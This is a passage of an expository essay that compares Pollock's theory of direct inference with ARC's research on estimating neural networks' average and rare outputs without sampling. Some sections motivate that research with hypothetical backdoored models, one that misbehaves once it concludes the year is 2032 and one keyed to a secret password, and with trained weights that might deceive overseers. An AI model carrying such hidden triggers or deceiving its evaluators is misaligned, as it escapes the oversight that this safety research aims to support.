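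A better reply is that the probability we assign to the return of Fred's cancer should already reflect how weak our evidence is. If we knew nothing that favored either outcome, we might believe to degree 0.5 that his cancer will return. Assuming independence, "both" would then have a probability of 0.35 and "neither" 0.15, so the probability of rain given that one of these is true would stay at 0.7. Someone who believes to degree 0.3 that the cancer will return accepts odds of 7 to 3 against it. These balance the odds of 7 to 3 for rain, so her probability of rain would fall to 0.5. If she finds that unreasonable, she should reconsider whether her evidence about Fred supports 0.3.

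### Williamson's alternative

Williamson keeps direct inference and gives up the standard Bayesian assumption that all our conditional degrees of belief come from one probability function. On his view, each body of evidence has its own function. The three numbers for Cheesewright then belong to three different functions, so they cannot be inconsistent with one another. Kyburg had similarly given up conditionalization in response to Levi.

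Williamson requires each belief function to fit what we know about chances or frequencies. Among the functions that fit, he chooses the most noncommittal, the one with the greatest entropy. For a single yes-or-no question, this means choosing the permitted degree of belief closest to one half.

Suppose 17 people in a sample of 100 got a cough. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the general rate runs from about 0.10 to 0.24. Williamson's method sets our degree of belief that Cheesewright will get a cough at 0.24, the end of the interval closest to one half. With 99 percent confidence, the interval would be wider and the answer would be about 0.27. The confidence level depends on how much we would lose by being wrong, so two people with the same sample can reach different answers. Statistical induction and direct inference in Pollock's theory give about 0.17.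 That estimate is better for an insurer with thousands of customers, because she would overcharge them if she consistently moved her estimates for rare events toward one half.

Schurz argued that methods like Williamson's tacitly assume that every possible rate is equally likely beforehand. In his example, a coin lands heads 30 times in 100 tosses. The method seems to imply that the coin is biased, but someone who was confident that it was fair might attribute the result to chance. Suppose she thinks that only one coin in a thousand is biased, and that all degrees of bias are equally likely. By Bayes's theorem, she should still think it about 70 percent likely that this coin is fair. Williamson agrees that what we know about coins should affect the conclusion, but does not say how. He denies that his method assumes equal likelihoods, because a person can use it without assigning prior probabilities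 to rates.

In his 2023 reply, Schurz objected that giving up the single function means no longer trying to explain how our beliefs depend on the evidence. Williamson still explains this dependence, since his two steps lead from evidence to belief. But he has no general rule for how beliefs based on one body of evidence should fit those based on another, and Levi's example of Smith and the two urns shows what can go wrong without such a rule.

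Schurz also revised Reichenbach's rule. He puts everything we know about Cheesewright into the description of the class. If there are no statistics for that class, we estimate the rate from what we do know. This is very close to Pollock's approach to Dan the driver. Schurz does not give a general method for making the estimate, but Pollock's nonclassical direct inference is one.

Bayesians are still working out which evidence is admissible. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) discusses an observation by Wallmann and James Hawthorne that unexpected information can defeat even ordinary direct inferences. Suppose a fair coin has landed and there is an independent 50 percent chance of rain. If we learn only that the coin landed heads or it rained, the probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The paper shows that such defeaters remain common even in a richer formal framework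 that includes probabilities of probabilities. In *Formal consistency of the principal principle revisited*, Wroński, Gyenis and Cocchiaro (2025) state exactly how a person's degrees of belief must relate to a set of possible chance functions to satisfy Lewis's principal principle. They also find problems with the idea that admissible evidence must be probabilistically independent of the event in question.

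### What survives

Most of these objections concern extra information, such as the number of white balls in an urn or the fact that Cheesewright does not have tuberculosis. The critics disagree about how that information should change the conclusion, but Thorn, Schurz and Williamson all accept Pollock's view that statistics about a class can justify a probability for one of its members until we learn something more relevant. They also keep some form of the preference for narrower classes that Pollock shared with Reichenbach. Pollock's use of broad statistics as evidence about a narrower property also survives the objections.

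Pollock's list of defeaters needs revision. The ACME urn example shows that information about a narrower class can defeat a direct inference even when it is compatible with the original figure, so it is not enough to check whether the narrower class has a different known rate. Thorn's defeaters cover such cases, and his relevance test is a more definite restriction on direct inference than projectibility was. Neither removes the doubts about collective defeat, possible worlds or the equal weighting of subsets, and Pollock's own answer to the urn example depends on that weighting.

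## Estimating the behavior of one particular neural network, 2022 to 2026

In his last papers, Pollock treated two properties as independent until he had a reason not to. Since 2022, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep AI systems from acting against human intentions, have used a similar default to estimate how a particular neural network behaves. They want to calculate its average output from its internal numbers, without running it on examples.

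### What there is to estimate

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest kinds, does this in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by factors called weights and adds up the results. An activation function then changes the sum. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest alone. A network with four hidden layers (those between the input and the output) and 256 neurons in each layer has 5 × 256 × 256 = 327,680 weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does its task well.

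Once we know a network's weights, we can calculate its output for any input. If we also specify how often each input occurs, the average output is a definite number. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and 4 and two independent inputs, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A whole network has no such simple formula, because its later layers combine numbers that are neither normal nor independent.

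The usual solution is Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs and averages the outputs. Halving the typical error takes four times as many runs.

The probability of a rare bad output is also an average, because it equals the average score when each bad output scores 1 and every other output scores 0. Sampling is of little use for estimating it, because we will probably not see a one-in-a-million output in 10,000 runs, and we could not tell it from a one-in-a-trillion output. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, explains that such events still matter because they can become much more likely when the inputs change. He imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032.

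Most theoretical work on wide random networks holds the input fixed and studies how the output varies over random choices of the weights. Suppose the network's last step multiplies our neuron's output by one more weight, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Averaged over all choices of that weight, the result is 0. But if the network's actual weight is 0.5, the average over inputs is about 1, and if it is −0.5, the average is about −1. ARC aims to estimate the average over inputs for the network's actual weights. It averages over random weights only afterward, to measure how large a method's errors are on typical networks.

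### Presuming independence

The approach began with mathematics. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) observed that mathematicians can often make good estimates of quantities they cannot calculate. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About 7.2 percent of numbers near a million are prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about 0.52 percent of numbers near a million would start a twin pair.

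We can improve this estimate by accounting for how the two events are related. A prime x near a million is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. But x is not a multiple of 3, so x + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third. This multiplies its chance of being prime by (1/2)/(2/3), or 3/4. Each larger prime lowers the chance slightly further. Together, these corrections raise the first estimate by about 32 percent, to 0.69 percent.

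Presuming independence can also give a completely wrong answer. The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even, but presuming independence implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues point out that the probabilities in these arguments measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone will notice a relation that changes the whole estimate.

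The paper's goal is a program, called a heuristic estimator, that could do this kind of reasoning by fixed rules. It would take a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess, presuming independence where no argument shows a relation. Unlike a proof checker, which produces no result until it receives a valid proof, a heuristic estimator would always return a number, which new arguments could change.

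The estimates should also be consistent with one another. For instance, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates. Suppose A and B can each be 0 or 1, and we can prove nothing else about them. Exactly one of the four combinations is true, so their estimated chances should add up to 1. An estimator that always took the midpoint between the proven bounds would give each combination 1/2, for a total of 2. Presuming independence gives each 1/4. The authors also wanted an estimator to respect proofs and to ignore irrelevant or repeated arguments, but in 2022 they knew of none with all these properties.

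Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, added that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before anyone computes a digit, each of the 20 has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5. Before the proof, that digit could have been anything from 0 to 9, so the ten possible new estimates ranged from 85.5 to 94.5 and averaged 90. If they had averaged 92, the estimate should have been 92 before the proof.

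The true sum is 78, so the proof about the first digit made the estimate slightly less accurate. A valid argument can therefore make an estimate worse, and the requirement rules out only errors we could have foreseen. The requirement also applies to relations between estimates. If an estimate tends to be too high whenever the estimate of some other quantity is high, we could improve it by subtracting a multiple of the other estimate.

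These requirements are hard to use as tests because they concern an estimator's guesses about its own output, and a program could satisfy some of them by treating such questions as a special case. The 2024 paper therefore also considers whether an estimator's errors average to zero over a known collection of problems. Even this can be hard to achieve. For the expected product of correlated normal variables, the paper proves that computing a certain simple kind of accurate estimate is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a large logic puzzle.

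### Carrying cumulants through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) showed that a method of this general kind can beat sampling on MLPs with random weights. At each layer, the method keeps numbers called cumulants, which summarize how the neurons' values vary as the input varies. First-order cumulants are the means. Second-order cumulants are the covariances, which measure how two neurons vary together, and include each neuron's variance. Third-order cumulants measure how three neurons vary together beyond what their means and covariances explain, and so on. In a normal distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero.

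For two variables,

average of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

Presuming independence means setting the covariance to zero. With three variables there is also a third-order term, and we can keep the covariances and drop only that term, which is a milder assumption. The method works through the network as follows:

1. It starts with the inputs, which all have mean 0, variance 1 and no other nonzero cumulants.
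2. It calculates the cumulants of each layer's weighted sums. This step is exact, given the cumulants of the previous layer.
3. It estimates what the activation function does to the cumulants, by approximating the function with polynomials and dropping terms that should be small.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each layer and returns the means of the final outputs.

A very small network shows why the covariances matter. Our neuron has weights 3 and 4, and a second neuron receives the same two inputs with weights 4 and 3. A third neuron subtracts the second one's output from the first one's and applies ReLU. Its exact average output is about 0.28. Treating the first two neurons as independent and their difference as normal gives 1.65, which is far too high because their outputs nearly always rise and fall together. Including their covariance gives 0.39. The remaining error comes from treating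 the difference as normal, and higher cumulants can reduce it.

Wide networks are easier to estimate because each neuron adds up hundreds of terms, which makes its sum closer to normally distributed. With random weights, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, where n is the width. For a width of 256 this is about 1/16, and higher powers of 1/16 soon become negligible.

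A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separately calculate the terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one total from the next order. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped falling as they made the networks wider.

Researchers had been calculating means and variances this way since at least 1999, and others had added covariances. Wu and colleagues extended the method to cumulants of any order and worked out how large its errors are on random networks.

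### How it compares with sampling

Let ε be the typical error we accept. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total time is of order n²/ε². The best version of the new method takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

With cumulants up to order K, the squared error is of order 1/n^K. To match this for K = 3, sampling needs n³ runs, or about n⁵ steps. The basic cumulant method needs about n⁴ steps, because there are n³ third-order cumulants and each takes about n steps to update. Storing them more compactly reduces this to about n³. The general guarantee of n/ε² is weaker because the order has to be a whole number, so getting an error even slightly smaller than third-order cumulants provide requires computing the fourth order too.

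The theorem concerns the average error over random weights, with a fixed number of layers, as the width grows without limit. The squared error we accept must be no larger than about 1/n², and must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though the authors think they could extend it.

They tested the method on ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. For networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, their best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons measure computation in arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation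 for wide random MLPs* says that the method is often slower than sampling in running time, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

The researchers also tested their method on rare events. They replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input was above 3, and estimated how often it would be. They gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, its typical error was still under 30 percent of the true probability. For events this rare, sampling does worse than always guessing zero, because it nearly always returns zero and otherwise returns a figure that is far too high.

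Depth is the methods' main weakness, even on random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows with the number of layers L roughly as (L/n)^K. ARC says its methods "break down as the depth grows", and in 2026 it launched a contest for better ones, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, and the second used networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an August entry that averaged two estimates, with a weight of three quarters on the one from carrying covariances through the layers and one quarter on the one from sampling. The average did better than either estimate alone, so sampling was still useful at that depth.

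### The matching sampling principle

ARC sees random MLPs as one case of a broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which *Competing with sampling* sets out in detail. Roughly, the conjecture is that for every kind of network there is an estimator that takes no longer than sampling and is at least as accurate, given suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice may be about as long as the list of weights. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Informally, it means that the estimator deduces its answer from how the network works and never assumes that unexamined inputs behave like examined ones.

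Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, illustrates the difference by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 of them and find that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52 percent. A mechanistic estimate might instead start from the presumption that each number independently has a 50 percent chance. Adding the 520 to half of the unchecked numbers would then give an answer barely above 50 percent. The mechanistic answer is better here, because mathematicians have proved that the share approaches 50 percent as the range grows.

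If the true share had been 90 percent, the mechanistic estimator would still have been near 50 percent after 1,000 checks, while sampling would have come close to 90 percent right away. ARC accepts this because it believes that such a large departure from the default would always have an explanation, which someone could supply as advice. The principle depends mostly on this belief, which nobody has proved.

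Good advice can make an estimator far more efficient than sampling. In one of ARC's examples, a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million, so the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that chance, but an estimator that uses the three conditions can measure each one separately with about 3 million runs in total.

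The principle as first stated had a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the same advice to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. In another version, a second program has to find the advice while the network is being trained, in about the time training takes. ARC needs something like this in practice because it can't use advice that nobody can find.

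### Trained networks

Random weights rarely produce strong patterns among many neurons at once, but training can. Suppose ten neurons each take the value 1 or −1, and the first nine are independent and equally likely to be either. If the tenth always equals the product of the other nine, any nine of the ten are independent, and every cumulant that involves fewer than all ten neurons is the same as it would be without the pattern. A method that stops at the fourth order would estimate the average product of all ten as 0, although the product is always 1. Tracking every tenth-order cumulant in a layer of 256 neurons would take about 10²⁴ numbers.

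The advice would have to include which high-order cumulants matter. ARC compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice each time training changes the weights. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress but not a full solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final layer of weights.

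Other work on trained networks has been less encouraging. Hilton describes experiments with small language models of one to four layers and about a million weights. The task was to estimate how often a model would choose a particular word when the chance was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, using only enough computation for about 100,000 runs. ARC's best method split the numbers in the last hidden layer into two parts and treated the parts as independent, so that every first part could be combined with every second part. This beat plain sampling, but importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs that favor the event and then corrects for this, did better without assuming independence.

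In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* offered trained models with fewer than 1,500 weights as test cases. Later that year, when announcing the contest, ARC still described trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". Winer wrote in May that ARC did not fully understand any nontrivial problem in which an estimator needs advice about structure. By mid-November, no post on ARC's website gave a solution for a fully trained network.

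### Doubts about the program

ARC also recommends a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to its plans. One obstacle is that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model may complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" only because the sentence ended that way in its training text. If ARC accepts this as a brute fact about the data, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as a brute fact too.

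Winer answers by treating the data and the network differently. Training has optimized the weights to look good to us, and possibly to deceive us, but nothing has optimized the world's data in this way, so it is safe to learn about the data from samples as long as the analysis of the network is mechanistic. Simplicity is another reason to separate the two cases. The fact about Paris is short, whereas "the model always behaves well" is a claim about everything a very complicated object does, so it should follow from simpler facts. These answers make the goal clearer, but Winer says ARC has spent very little time on real data.

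Correlations in the data are a related problem. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a message is abusive, is written in Latin and asks about explosives, and each of these is true of one message in 10,000. If the three were independent, the probability of all of them occurring together would be one in a trillion. But a few users who enjoy provoking the model could make the combination far more common, and this might not be detectable from the weights, in which case even a perfect analysis of the network would give the wrong figure.

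Matolcsi also worried about how a program that looks for explanations would decide what to explain. It could spend all its time on facts about the world that the network had memorized and never reach the parts that matter for safety. ARC's newer formulation partly avoids this problem. The advice only has to describe the structure that training put into the weights, and the estimator handles unstructured details by calculating as many as it has time for. But finding that structure may be just as hard as choosing what to explain.

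It may even be impossible to find the structure from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this thoroughly, analyzing them would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it appears.

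A correct estimate can also be too small to be useful. If a model misbehaves only when it receives a secret 200-digit password, random digits will trigger it about once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts, and training to reduce that probability would hardly change the model. Hilton suggests estimating the probability over inputs that make the trigger more likely, which is easier than finding the trigger itself. For the model with the 2032 trigger, testers could randomize details of future news reports, such as the president's name, hoping that some versions would set it off. For the password, they would need to describe the right kind of input without knowing the password. Hilton thinks an estimator might be able to use an indirect description, such as "inputs that pass this check", but no existing method can do this for a large trained network.

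## How closely network estimation resembles Pollock's inferences

Christiano and colleagues call reasoning from the presumption of independence "defeasible", and like Pollock they describe some of its arguments as "prima facie". But neither they nor Wu and colleagues cite Pollock, and this comparison of the two lines of work seems to be the first.

### Three questions about a network

Suppose a particular network gives a bad output on 2 percent of random inputs from some distribution. This figure is a generic probability, which relates being such an input to producing a bad output. ARC's methods estimate probabilities of this kind. Once we fix the weights and the distribution, the figure is a mathematical fact, like a digit of pi.

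We can also ask what the network will do on one given input, which calls for direct inference from inputs. If we know only that the next input comes from that distribution, the probability of a bad output is 0.02. If we learn that the input is in Latin, and that the rate of bad outputs for Latin inputs is 0.1, we should use that rate instead. Once we have the input, we can run the network on it.

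Finally, inferring what this network does from how random networks behave calls for direct inference from weights, with the whole network as the single case. Suppose 1 percent of random networks of a certain shape give bad outputs on more than a tenth of their inputs. Someone who has a random network of that shape in an unopened file can assign a probability of 0.01 that it does this. When she opens the file and reads the weights, Pollock's PROB becomes 0 or 1, as it did when the agent read which digit of pi her envelope named.

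### A network small enough to calculate

A network with three hidden ReLU units shows how the answers can differ. Its inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each unit's weighted sum is then normally distributed too, and its standard deviation is the length of the unit's weight vector (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). As with the earlier neuron that had weights 3 and 4, the unit's average value after ReLU is its length divided by √(2π). The network multiplies each unit's value by an output weight and adds up the results, so

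average output = (a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + a₃ℓ₃) / √(2π),

where the a's are the output weights and the ℓ's are the lengths. For output weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 and lengths 1.3, 1.5 and 1.4, the sum is 0.65 − 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.91, and the average output is about 0.36.

Now suppose the output weights came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.4. Averaged over all such networks, the output is 0. If we know the lengths and read the output weights one at a time, we get these figures:

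| Output weights we have read | Mean of the average output, over networks that fit | Share of those networks with a positive average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 79% |
| 0.5, −0.2 | 0.14 | 73% |
| 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.36 | 100% |

Reading the weights works like subproperty defeat. Each weight we read puts the network in a narrower class, and the figure for that class replaces the previous one, as the accident rate for drivers with an earlier accident replaced the rate for young drivers in general. Using a narrower class improves estimates on average but can make a particular estimate worse, as happens when the second weight moves the estimate further from the true value of 0.36.

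Nobody had statistics for the narrowest class that contained Flint, because it contained only him. For this network, we can calculate everything we need to know about the narrowest class from the weights alone, but for larger networks the calculation becomes too long.

### Why the next layer needs defaults

The three-unit calculation is exact because a weighted sum of independent normal variables is normal, and because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the units are related. If we pass the output through one more ReLU, the average of the result also depends on how the units are related.

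If the three weight vectors point in the same direction, the units are active on the same inputs. Their combined output is never negative, so the second ReLU changes nothing and the average stays at 0.36. If the second unit's vector points the opposite way, that unit is active only when the other two are not, so the second ReLU removes its negative contribution and the average is (0.65 + 0.56)/√(2π), or about 0.48. If the vectors are at right angles, the units are independent and the average is about 0.41.

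We could measure the angles between three vectors, but a layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs. Even knowing how every pair is related would not be enough, because the values that reach the second ReLU are not normally distributed. Treating their sum as normal in the right-angle case would give 0.44 instead of 0.41. When we carry cumulants through the layers, we therefore track some of the relations and presume that the rest are zero.

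### What the presumption of independence rests on

Pollock justified the presumption by counting the ways of arranging a large set that fit the known rates. In nearly all of them, two properties are close to independent. Christiano and colleagues instead argue that if we have to guess, we have no reason to guess a positive correlation over a negative one. This argument is weaker because it doesn't show that the correlation is likely to be small.

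They also appeal to success in practice. After sampling Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard for a good argument.

For more than two quantities, one option is to use the distribution with the greatest entropy, which fits what we know and assumes as little else as possible. This is closer to Pollock's method than it may seem. The number of ways to sort a large population into groups grows with the entropy of the group sizes, so the most common arrangement is also the one with the greatest entropy. If we know only that 70 of 100 things are A and 60 are B, both methods estimate that 42 are both A and B.

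Shortcuts such as presuming that an unknown covariance is zero can break this agreement. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, as is that of Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. If we presume it is zero, the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. The maximum-entropy guess is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives a possible average of 0.42. In effect, this guess treats X and Z as independent once we know Y. Pollock similarly treated two diagnostic tests as independent once we know whether the patient has the disease.

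Pollock's method never gives impossible values, because it counts only arrangements that fit all the constraints. But with n properties, it may have to track 2ⁿ groups. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to find maximum-entropy estimates quickly for relations among many variables, so they used a faster method that sometimes gives impossible values.

The presumption has firmer support for wide random networks. Two random vectors with many components are nearly always almost perpendicular, so any two units in the first layer are almost independent. Wu and colleagues proved that their method's errors are small on average over random weights. Like Pollock, they rely on what is true of most members of a class. But Pollock had to choose to count every subset equally, whereas programmers actually draw a network's initial weights from a normal distribution.

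### Revising a number

When a defeater succeeds, Pollock's reasoner gives up a conclusion and may have nothing to replace it, whereas a heuristic estimator always has a number. According to Fermat's last theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. For n = 4, Christiano and colleagues first presumed independence and got a 2.8 percent chance that a solution exists. Ruling out one small case lowered this to 2.3 percent, and taking into account that multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another lowered it to 1.4 percent. Two further corrections raised it to 1.7 and then 2.2 percent. For n = 3, the first estimate was 100 percent, but an analysis of how solutions generate one another reduced it to 0.

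These revisions are more like direct inference, in which one rate replaces another, than like the statistical syllogism. There is also a close parallel to Pollock's formula for combining tests. Imagine a set of towns joined by one-way roads, where each road has a numerical weight. A tour visits every town once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its roads. We want the total weight of all the tours.

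A first estimate uses only the average weight of a road. We can improve it by looking at the roads that leave each town or at those that enter each town, but the two improved estimates may disagree. Christiano and colleagues combine them by multiplying them and dividing by the first estimate. If the first estimate is 100 and the improved ones are 150 and 120, the combined estimate is 180. (Their printed formula has an extra factor, the number of tours, which would give the wrong total even if every road had a weight of 1.) Pollock's formula combines odds in the same way, dividing by the odds before either test.

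Both formulas can fail when the conditions they treat as independent are not. When a few roads had very large weights, the combined estimate was sometimes much worse than the first estimate. It presumed that, in a random selection of roads, whether exactly one road leaves each town is independent of whether exactly one enters each town. Selecting the same road twice violates both conditions at once, just as cooking fumes can set off both gas sensors. Christiano and colleagues added a correction for repeated roads, and the estimates improved.

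Undercutting defeaters are harder to fit into this scheme. When a thing looks red under red light, the lighting gives us a reason to doubt that it is red without telling us what color it is. Christiano and colleagues want their estimator to abandon its answer about twin primes only for an argument that "undermines one of the independence assumptions and suggests an alternative estimate". An estimator that always worked this way would not respond to a reason for doubt that came without an alternative estimate.

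An estimator can give each of a million lottery tickets a one-in-a-million chance of winning without creating a paradox, since these chances add up to 1. The lottery paradox returns when someone turns a probability into a belief, such as "this network is safe" because it gives a bad output only once in a million inputs. If the network handles ten million independent inputs a day, we should expect about ten bad outputs, and the chance of a day without any is about 0.005 percent. Yet we could believe of each input that the network will handle it well, and Pollock's solution to the preface paradox would then let us conclude that nothing will go wrong all day. A company that kept the original probability would know to prepare for about ten failures.

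### Inputs that nobody has checked

Pollock's generic probabilities come from statistical induction, which ARC's mechanistic estimators are not allowed to use. As in Winer's example about prime factors, such an estimator cannot infer anything about unchecked cases from the ones it has checked.

Carnap rejected his simplest measure in 1950 because of a similar result. Under that measure, a reasoner who had seen 99 red marbles learned nothing about the last one. ARC accepts this result because it wants the estimate to come from the reason for the outputs, which someone has to supply as advice. If the advice shows that only the first ten binary digits matter, there are 1,024 cases. A hundred checks, each with a different combination of those digits, then cover almost a tenth of all inputs.

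Christiano and colleagues accept induction as evidence. They say a thousand random checks with the same result would be more convincing than a heuristic argument, though the checks would not show why the result holds. Pollock wanted a theory of everything a reasoner should believe, whereas a mechanistic estimator deals with only one kind of evidence. Anyone deciding whether to use a network would want the results of random checks as well as the mechanistic estimate.

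### Cherry-picked arguments

A person can mislead an estimator with valid arguments by choosing which ones to present. The 2024 paper by Christiano and colleagues uses the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120. With no digits known, the estimate is 90, and the true sum is 78. Suppose a salesman who wants a high estimate proves the value of every digit that is 5 or more. These nine digits add up to 60, so the estimate rises to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5.

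Pollock can treat the selection as further information about the digits. If we know the salesman's method, we know that each digit he left out is between 0 and 4. Digits in that range average 2, so our estimate becomes 60 + 11 × 2 = 82. But an estimator given only the proofs cannot make this correction. Christiano and colleagues say that robust estimates would require reasonable beliefs about how someone chose the arguments.

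Hearing from both sides may not improve an estimate. In a simplified version of one of their examples, 100 terms of a sum are worth 2 each and 200 are worth −1 each, so the sum is 0. An estimator that expects each unknown term to be 0 starts with the right answer. If one side then reveals all 100 positive terms and the other reveals 100 of the negative ones, the estimate rises to 100.

### Does anything play the part of projectibility?

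The salesman's proofs concern ordinary digits, and the problem is how he chose them. Arguments about prime numbers offer a closer counterpart to Pollock's gerrymandered defeaters. Mathematicians often treat the primes as a random set that contains each number x above 1 with probability 1/ln x. We could try to improve this model by proving that the primes have some property and then considering only random sets with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that we can reach any conclusion this way if we may use any property.

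For example, the primes by definition have the property of either being exactly the set of primes or containing no two numbers between 10,000 and 10,100 that differ by 2. A random set has practically no chance of being exactly the set of primes, so nearly all random sets with this property contain no such pair. We would conclude that there are no twin primes in that range, but there are four pairs, beginning with 10,007 and 10,009. The property has the same form as "this theorem or a false one".

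Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that rejects "spurious" arguments, but they do not define the term. They propose to collect arguments that mathematicians find compelling, keep some private as a test, and see whether misleading arguments can move an estimator away from the accepted answers. This resembles Goodman's view that we justify rules of induction by their fit with the inductions we accept. We could learn from such a test that an estimator works without learning what makes an argument spurious.

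ARC's restrictions on advice help a little. The advice must be short and help with many randomly chosen questions, and the artificial property of the primes would be useless for most of them. But ARC judges the advice as a whole, so useful advice could still contain one bad trick. The length limit would not exclude the trick either, since it takes only a sentence to state.

Requiring an estimator's errors to average to zero over similar problems brings back the problem of the reference class, because someone has to decide which problems are similar. The requirement also doesn't guarantee a sensible answer in a particular case. Christiano and colleagues tried it on estimating the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, we multiply one number from each row, never using a column twice, and add up the products for all such choices. Their estimator met the requirement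 but sometimes gave a negative permanent for a table of positive numbers. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing in advance which relations their method tracks. Nobody can then introduce an artificial relation, but the method also misses any real one that was left out. Nothing so far does the general job that Pollock gave to projectibility, though he had no definition of it either.

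### Training as a defeater

Suppose someone trains the three-unit network to give larger outputs by adjusting only its output weights. The average output rises fastest if each output weight increases in proportion to its unit's length. One large step could change the weights from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 to about 1.02, 0.40 and 0.96, raising the average from 0.36 to 1.30. Only about 1 in 2,600 networks with the same lengths and random output weights has an average that high.

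Training selects weights, as the dog trained to avoid red balls selected balls from the barrel. Once we know a network has been trained, we should stop inferring its behavior from statistics about random networks. For the three-unit network, we can still calculate the exact average from the trained weights. For a deep network, the calculation relies on defaults that we trust because they work well for most random weights, so training gives us a reason to doubt the calculation too.

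Pollock's rule of subproperty defeat doesn't quite cover this case, because it requires a known rate for the narrower class, and the rates for trained networks are mostly unknown. Nonclassical direct inference would even lead us to expect trained networks to behave like random ones, just as we expect young drivers whose girlfriends are named Martha to have the usual accident rate. But people train networks to change what they do, and it usually works, so experience gives us good evidence that training affects the rates, unlike a girlfriend's name. This evidence undercuts the inference without supplying a new figure, and a heuristic estimator has trouble with defeaters of that kind.

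If the selection is simple enough, we can calculate a new figure. Suppose a program generates a million random sets of output weights for the three-unit network and keeps the set with the highest average output. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is usually almost five standard deviations above the mean, which here gives an average output of about 1.9. ARC considers a similar program that searches for unusual weights. In a large network, the structure of the chosen weights might not show that they were unusual. This information could come only from a program that had monitored the search, and ARC accepts that the estimator would have to rely on that program's output.

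Ordinary training is much harder to summarize. In one version of its conjecture, ARC asks for estimates that are accurate on average over the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights. In Pollock's terms, the reference property is "being a network that this training process produces", which is much more relevant than "having random weights". We could collect statistics for this class by training many networks and testing each one, but that would take a great deal of compute for large models.

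There is a little evidence that the defaults remain useful during training, at least in small networks. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, using their estimates in place of sampled outputs. This worked well, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar amount of computation. They suggest this may be because their methods have good guarantees only for random networks.

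For larger networks, they suggest treating the weights as structure selected by training plus a random remainder. Similarly, an insurer who knows about Dan's earlier accident uses the rate for drivers with an accident and assumes that his other traits make no difference. But the insurer has a record of the accident, whereas nobody yet has a general way to identify the structure in a trained network.
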